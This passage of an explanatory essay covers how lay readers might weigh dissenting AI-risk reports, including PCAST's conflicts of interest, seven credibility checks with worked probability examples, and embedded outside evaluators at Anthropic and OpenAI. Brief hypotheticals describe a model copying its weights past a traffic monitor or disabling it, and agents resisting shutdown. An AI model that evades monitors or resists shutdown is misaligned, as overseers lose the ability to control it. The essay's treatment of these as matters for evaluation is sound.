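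The direction of this interest is much clearer than that of the UN panel's donors. OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a coordinated slowdown, and neither had anyone among the 13. Nvidia and Meta did have people among them, and according to Huo, both companies have opposed a coordinated slowdown. PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reports that Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November, so readers should check whether he is still on the council and what stake he has kept in the company.

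In R&D World's *A science council without scientists*, Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists said of the science council's members, "What they lack in scientific credentials, they make up for in conflicts of interest." The article notes that 20 of the 30 members of President Biden's council belonged to the National Academies. Jones's organisation had sued the government over a climate report, so she is not neutral, but anyone can verify the members' stakes. Su, who served on both councils, is well qualified to judge what chips can do, but few of her colleagues have published research on whether people can control advanced AI.

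#### Ethics rules and waivers

Federal law forbids government employees to take part in a "particular matter" that affects their own finances. It also covers outside advisers whom the government classes as special government employees, but not those it appoints to represent an industry. The order describes PCAST's outside members as "distinguished individuals and representatives", so a reader needs to know how the White House has classed each member.

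An official can waive the rule for an adviser whom the law covers if the need for the adviser's expertise outweighs the conflict. Regulations also let members of advisory committees work on matters that affect their employers no differently from the rest of the industry. This exemption doesn't cover conflicts from owning shares, and Zuckerberg and Ellison hold most of their wealth in shares. But the rule applies only to a "particular matter", and a broad report on AI risk may not count as one, in which case they could help write it without a waiver. Compliance with the law would therefore be weak evidence that an adviser is unbiased.

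PCAST can hardly be independent of the task force that commissioned it to write the report when its leaders attend the task force's meetings. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was previously Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, co-chairs PCAST and is an outside participant in the task force. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser and PCAST's other co-chair, attended the task force's meeting on 12 November, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*.

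In 2025 the White House gave Sacks ethics waivers for his work on cryptocurrency and AI. *The New York Times* later counted 708 technology investments he had kept, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His representatives said he had followed the rules. The waivers concerned his work as an adviser at the time and may not cover the council's report.

#### What happened to the November meeting

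PCAST was due to meet on 6 November to advise the task force. The administration postponed the meeting that day, and the Energy Department's website listed 13 November as the new date, according to CNA's *Trump administration delays meeting of high-profile tech panel*. The department withdrew that date by email without setting another, according to a Reuters report carried in 凤凰网's *科技股大跌次日，美国白宫突然取消顶级科技顾问会议* (2026). The White House did not explain why. There is no sign that the council met on 13 November.

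At the task force's closed meeting on 12 November, officials recommended that agencies limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months to encourage more reporting. On 3 December, the task force met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump, including Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The council may therefore have to assess risks that some of its members' companies have promised to manage.

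By early December the council did not appear to have published its report, and it may not dissent. The task force asked about the control of AI models, a central mainstream concern, and Kupor has said that the government should verify companies' safety claims instead of waiting for the companies to vouch for themselves. A report recommending limits on the most powerful systems would also be a statement against most members' interests.

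When the report appears, readers should first find out who wrote it. The executive order lets the council create smaller groups to do preliminary work, which may include specialists that the 13-member council lacks. Their names and interests matter as much as those of the famous people on the cover. Readers should also look for a list of members who stepped aside, any waivers, and the records of a public meeting at which the full council discussed the draft. FACA requires balance and openness, and the order gives most of the president's duties under that law to the energy secretary, whose department broke it with the climate report.

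The source of the evidence needs checking too. The government's centre for testing AI models has been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If the council relies on the centre's tests, it should publish all the results, including any unwelcome to the White House. It should also say whether it examined the complete records of the Hugging Face attack or only the companies' summaries.

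## What should a dissenting assessment of AI risk have to show?

Lay readers will have to judge more assessments of AI risk after PCAST's report, and they can decide in advance what any such assessment should have to show. Deciding first helps because people judge the same evidence more harshly when they dislike its conclusion. The seven checks below combine rules and practices that courts, scientific bodies and AI evaluators already use, but no official body has adopted them as a set.

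### The seven checks

1. The authors state exactly which claim they dispute and what would change their minds. "AI is not an existential threat" is so vague that almost nothing could refute it. The idea comes from Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, wants outsiders to verify or falsify specific safety claims by developers.
2. They say who chose them and who set the question. This detects a panel whose conclusion anyone could have predicted from its membership, which FACA's balance requirement is also meant to prevent.
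3. They itemise their interests, with dates, and describe any power the sponsor had over publication. The studies of tobacco and drug research are the reason to ask about money. Dates matter because interests change. Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive 11 days after he resigned, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. On publication, METR (2026) set a useful example when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and disclosed that the company's communications and legal team had to approve its post.
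4. Qualified outsiders review the work, and the authors publish the reviews with their replies. This detects mistakes and shows whether the authors brushed objections aside. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does it, and the OMB bulletin requires something similar of US agencies.
5. They answer the strongest evidence against their conclusion. This detects selective citation. English courts require it of expert witnesses, and Anderson's test for dialogic irrationality has a similar purpose.
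6. They describe which models and data they could examine, and on what conditions. This detects conclusions that go further than the evidence the authors saw. METR does this by opening its reports with a summary of what the developer removed.
7. They make dated forecasts with probabilities. These eventually expose overconfidence and build the kind of track record that Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence.

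### An invented report

Suppose an association of AI companies publishes a report in which five computer scientists conclude that the risk of losing control of AI is negligible. A reader who had estimated a 10% chance of a severe loss of control by 2035 applies the checks.

| Check | What she finds | Effect on the report's weight as testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Negligible" means below 0.1% by 2035, and the authors would go above 5% if an agent evaded shutdown for a week | Pass: she knows what they are asserting. Without a figure or date, she would have nothing definite to update on |
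| Selection | The association picked five people who had already called the danger exaggerated | Fail: their agreement is worth almost nothing |
| Interests | The authors list their fees and shares, and the association could not block publication | Pass: nobody could have suppressed an unwelcome draft, though the shares still count against the authors |
| Review | Two outside specialists' reviews appear with replies | Pass: a small gain, because reviewers miss many errors |
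| Contrary evidence | The authors never discuss the Hugging Face attack | Fail: a large loss, because they may have left out other evidence too |
| Access | They tested only public versions of the models, and admit it | Partial pass: their word carries some weight for those models, but little for unreleased ones |
| Forecasts | They give a 2% chance that a developer will report an agent resisting shutdown for a day by the end of 2028 | Pass: little gain until the date arrives |

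The report passes four checks outright, but the way the association chose the authors outweighs all of them, so the reader shouldn't simply count passes. If a panel chosen this way would report "negligible" with probability 0.95 when no loss of control is coming and 0.90 when one is, the report should lower her estimate of the risk only from 10% to about 9.5%. The outside reviewers could add evidence if they endorsed the conclusion, but then she would be relying on their testimony.

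Now suppose that a university chose a mixed panel for its members' qualifications, and the panel had access to unreleased models and addressed the Hugging Face attack. The panel might report that the risk is negligible with probability 0.8 if no loss of control is coming and 0.3 if one is. That report would lower a reader's probability of loss of control from 10% to 4%.

If the forecast event later happened, and worried experts had given it a 30% chance, the outcome would favour their view over the authors' by 15 to one.

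The association's report may also contain arguments that the reader can check. Suppose the authors calculate that an AI model with two terabytes of files would need about 4.4 hours to copy itself over a connection of one gigabit per second. A monitor that inspected outgoing traffic every ten minutes would have about 26 chances to detect the copying. Anyone can confirm the arithmetic, and whether it is correct doesn't depend on who chose the authors. But the reader still has to trust them about the size of the files, the speed of the connection and whether the model could disable the monitor, which a developer would know but she probably can't find out.

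### The evidence is inside the companies

Berkeley Earth could test the official temperature record because weather stations' readings were available to outsiders. Nobody outside an AI company can similarly examine its training records, unreleased models or logs of what its agents did. Auditors can typically use only the interfaces available to any customer, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a summary of a paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues.

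Even an evaluator with deep access may be unable to share what it learns. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of AI in its own research, but called this figure very uncertain.

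METR could state its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A table lists the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what the missing evidence means. Readers who think METR overestimated the speed-up or underestimated the danger can't reanalyse the data.

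Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That may be true, but Anthropic also decides which details count as sensitive.

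### How outsiders get access in late 2026

Before September 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models from a distance. Anthropic and OpenAI then promised "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with access like an employee's.

Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviewed a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in a lower tier whose members need Anthropic's approval to publish.

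OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, sets out the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it separately. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so.

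These terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and employees need the company's advance approval to speak freely to Apollo, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said evaluators discover their blind spots through such conversations. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It had recently fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, accused it of quietly abandoning Altman's promise. Korbak may hold a grudge, but he knew how access worked because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

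Under the White House accord, six companies have also promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The auditors will assess whether each company's safety controls work and report to an independent committee of its board. The companies aim to have these committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA (2026). But the accord is voluntary and specifies neither a common auditor nor a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore both say they passed an audit after very different examinations.

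State laws can turn such promises into duties. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but not to hire an auditor. In November, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act. According to Lau and colleagues, her version would require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, and would override only less strict state laws. A legal duty would matter most when a developer and its evaluators are on bad terms, because the developer can end a voluntary arrangement after an embarrassing report.

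### What makes an evaluator independent?

Several groups have published standards for evaluators, but none binds the whole industry. NAAIMES (2026), a network of nine countries and the European Union, issued a best-practice document in July. Brundage and colleagues proposed eight principles for audits, including independence, rigour, access to information and continuous monitoring. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they examine and don't depend on it financially or operationally.

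Anthropic's rule is a good one, but operational independence is hard to achieve, even for an unpaid evaluator such as METR. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face attack, argued that the two groups' access to future incidents depends entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, so either company could favour lenient ones without instructing anyone.

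METR's record at Anthropic is some evidence against that worry, though it covers only one evaluator and one company. In May, METR reviewed the company's report on the risks of automated research and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey the company had relied on, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. Anthropic gave METR deeper access a few months later. In November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). An evaluator that agrees on one point and disagrees on another, with reasons for both, is more credible than one that always reaches the same verdict.

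Readers should also ask what else the evaluator sells, because an adviser whose clients want to adopt AI has a reason to find AI safe, even if the adviser owns no shares in a developer. For example, Anthropic has engaged Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments deploy AI, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

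### Objections to the standard

A critic can pass these checks without much money or inside access. Stating a claim precisely, listing interests, answering contrary evidence and making forecasts cost little. For the check on access, authors only have to say what they could examine, so a critic who used public evidence can pass by limiting her conclusions to what that evidence supports. Someone could still object that the checks favour well-funded insiders, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months and a lone critic with a newsletter can't place six people inside a company. But the lone critic may be freer to publish than an evaluator who signed a confidentiality agreement.

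Funding would still determine who gets to examine the most important evidence. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on the company it assesses. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, start the fund. That would weaken each company's influence over its evaluator, but the industry could still favour lenient evaluators unless outsiders decided who received the money.

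De Melo-Martín and Intemann's worry about tests for harmful dissent also applies to these checks, because officials or companies could use a failed check as an excuse to ignore a critic who has found a real mistake. The checks should therefore determine only how much to trust an author's word, not whether she may publish or whether her arguments need an answer. They also have to apply to the majority, and the UN panel, for example, would fail the check on published reviews.

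Secrecy is a harder problem because some evidence is dangerous to release. The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators explain their purpose and methods but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or break a safeguard, according to a summary by UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute. Authors can also state how much of their conclusion depends on evidence they had to leave out, as METR does. A second evaluator, chosen by someone else, could examine the same confidential evidence and report whether it reached the same conclusion. If none of this is possible, the authors may have a good excuse for failing the check on access, but readers still haven't seen the evidence and should give the report no more weight than if there were no excuse.

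Nearly everyone who understands frontier AI has worked for a developer, taken a grant from a donor worried about AI or built a reputation on one side of the dispute. Excluding them all would leave few specialists. But their interests differ in size and direction. If a researcher with shares in an AI company and one whose nonprofit raises money by warning about AI both accept a claim, their interests are unlikely to explain why. An organiser can therefore choose people whose interests conflict, while keeping those with large financial stakes out of the final decision.

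### Warnings need the same checks

An alarming report should have to pass the same checks as a reassuring one. If a donor who fears AI picks five authors because they share that fear, their warning is as predictable as the industry association's reassurance. With the same probabilities as before, 0.95 and 0.90, the warning should raise the reader's estimate from 10% to only about 10.5%. An author who predicts catastrophe without a date fails the check on forecasts, and one who ignores the safeguards that have worked fails the check on contrary evidence.

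METR's finding that Anthropic is speeding up is fairly credible. METR gave a range as well as an estimate, said who could redact the report, and discussed reasons it might be wrong. For example, the index of test scores behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it might exaggerate real improvement. METR also gave little weight to informal polls of Anthropic employees, some of whom guessed that they were working up to 12 times as fast. The report is weakest on access, because readers can't see most of the evidence. The finding is also about the speed of progress, so it isn't a forecast of catastrophe.

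The great harm that could come from missing a catastrophe is a good reason to act on a low probability, but not to think the probability is higher than the evidence suggests. Some people think this harm also justifies judging warnings more leniently, but a reader who uses it for both purposes counts it twice.

### When should a dissent change a decision?

A report can change what a reader believes without changing what she should do. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a harm of size L that otherwise has probability p. On average the precaution pays for itself if

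p × L > C, or p > C / L.

If the precaution costs 1 and the harm is 50, the precaution is worth taking when the probability of harm is above 1/50, or 2%. The mixed panel's reassuring report lowered the reader's estimate from 10% to 4%. This reduces the precaution's expected benefit from 5 to 2, but it is still worth taking because it costs only 1.

The same report would change the decision of someone who began at 3%, because it would lower her estimate to about 1.1%. To change the first reader's decision, a dissent would have to lower her estimate from 10% to below 2%. That requires evidence at least 5.4 times as likely if there is no danger as if there is, and for the mixed panel's report that ratio is only about 2.7. Two such reports would be enough if their errors were independent, since together they would lower the first reader's estimate to about 1.5%. If both panels relied on the same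 developer's tests, her estimate might have to stay near 4%.

A dissent can also change the decision by showing that the precaution is expensive or ineffective. If the precaution cost 3 instead of 1, or cost 1 but worked only a third of the time, the threshold would rise to 6%, and lowering the risk estimate from 10% to 4% would be enough to reject it. Officials can usually choose among several precautions, so a credible reassuring report may justify dropping the expensive ones and keeping the cheap ones. At 10%, the reader should pay up to 5 for a precaution that works, and at 4% she should pay up to 2.

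The formula assumes she has to decide now. A dissenter who thinks the danger is real but decades away might persuade her to postpone a precaution she could adopt just as easily later. She would have much less reason to wait if the precaution took years to build, or if the first clear sign of danger might come too late to act on.

People who agree on every probability may still choose differently because they disagree about how bad the harm would be. This is the problem of inductive risk again. For someone who puts the harm at 20 instead of 50, the threshold for taking the precaution is 5%, and the mixed panel's report is a reason to drop it.
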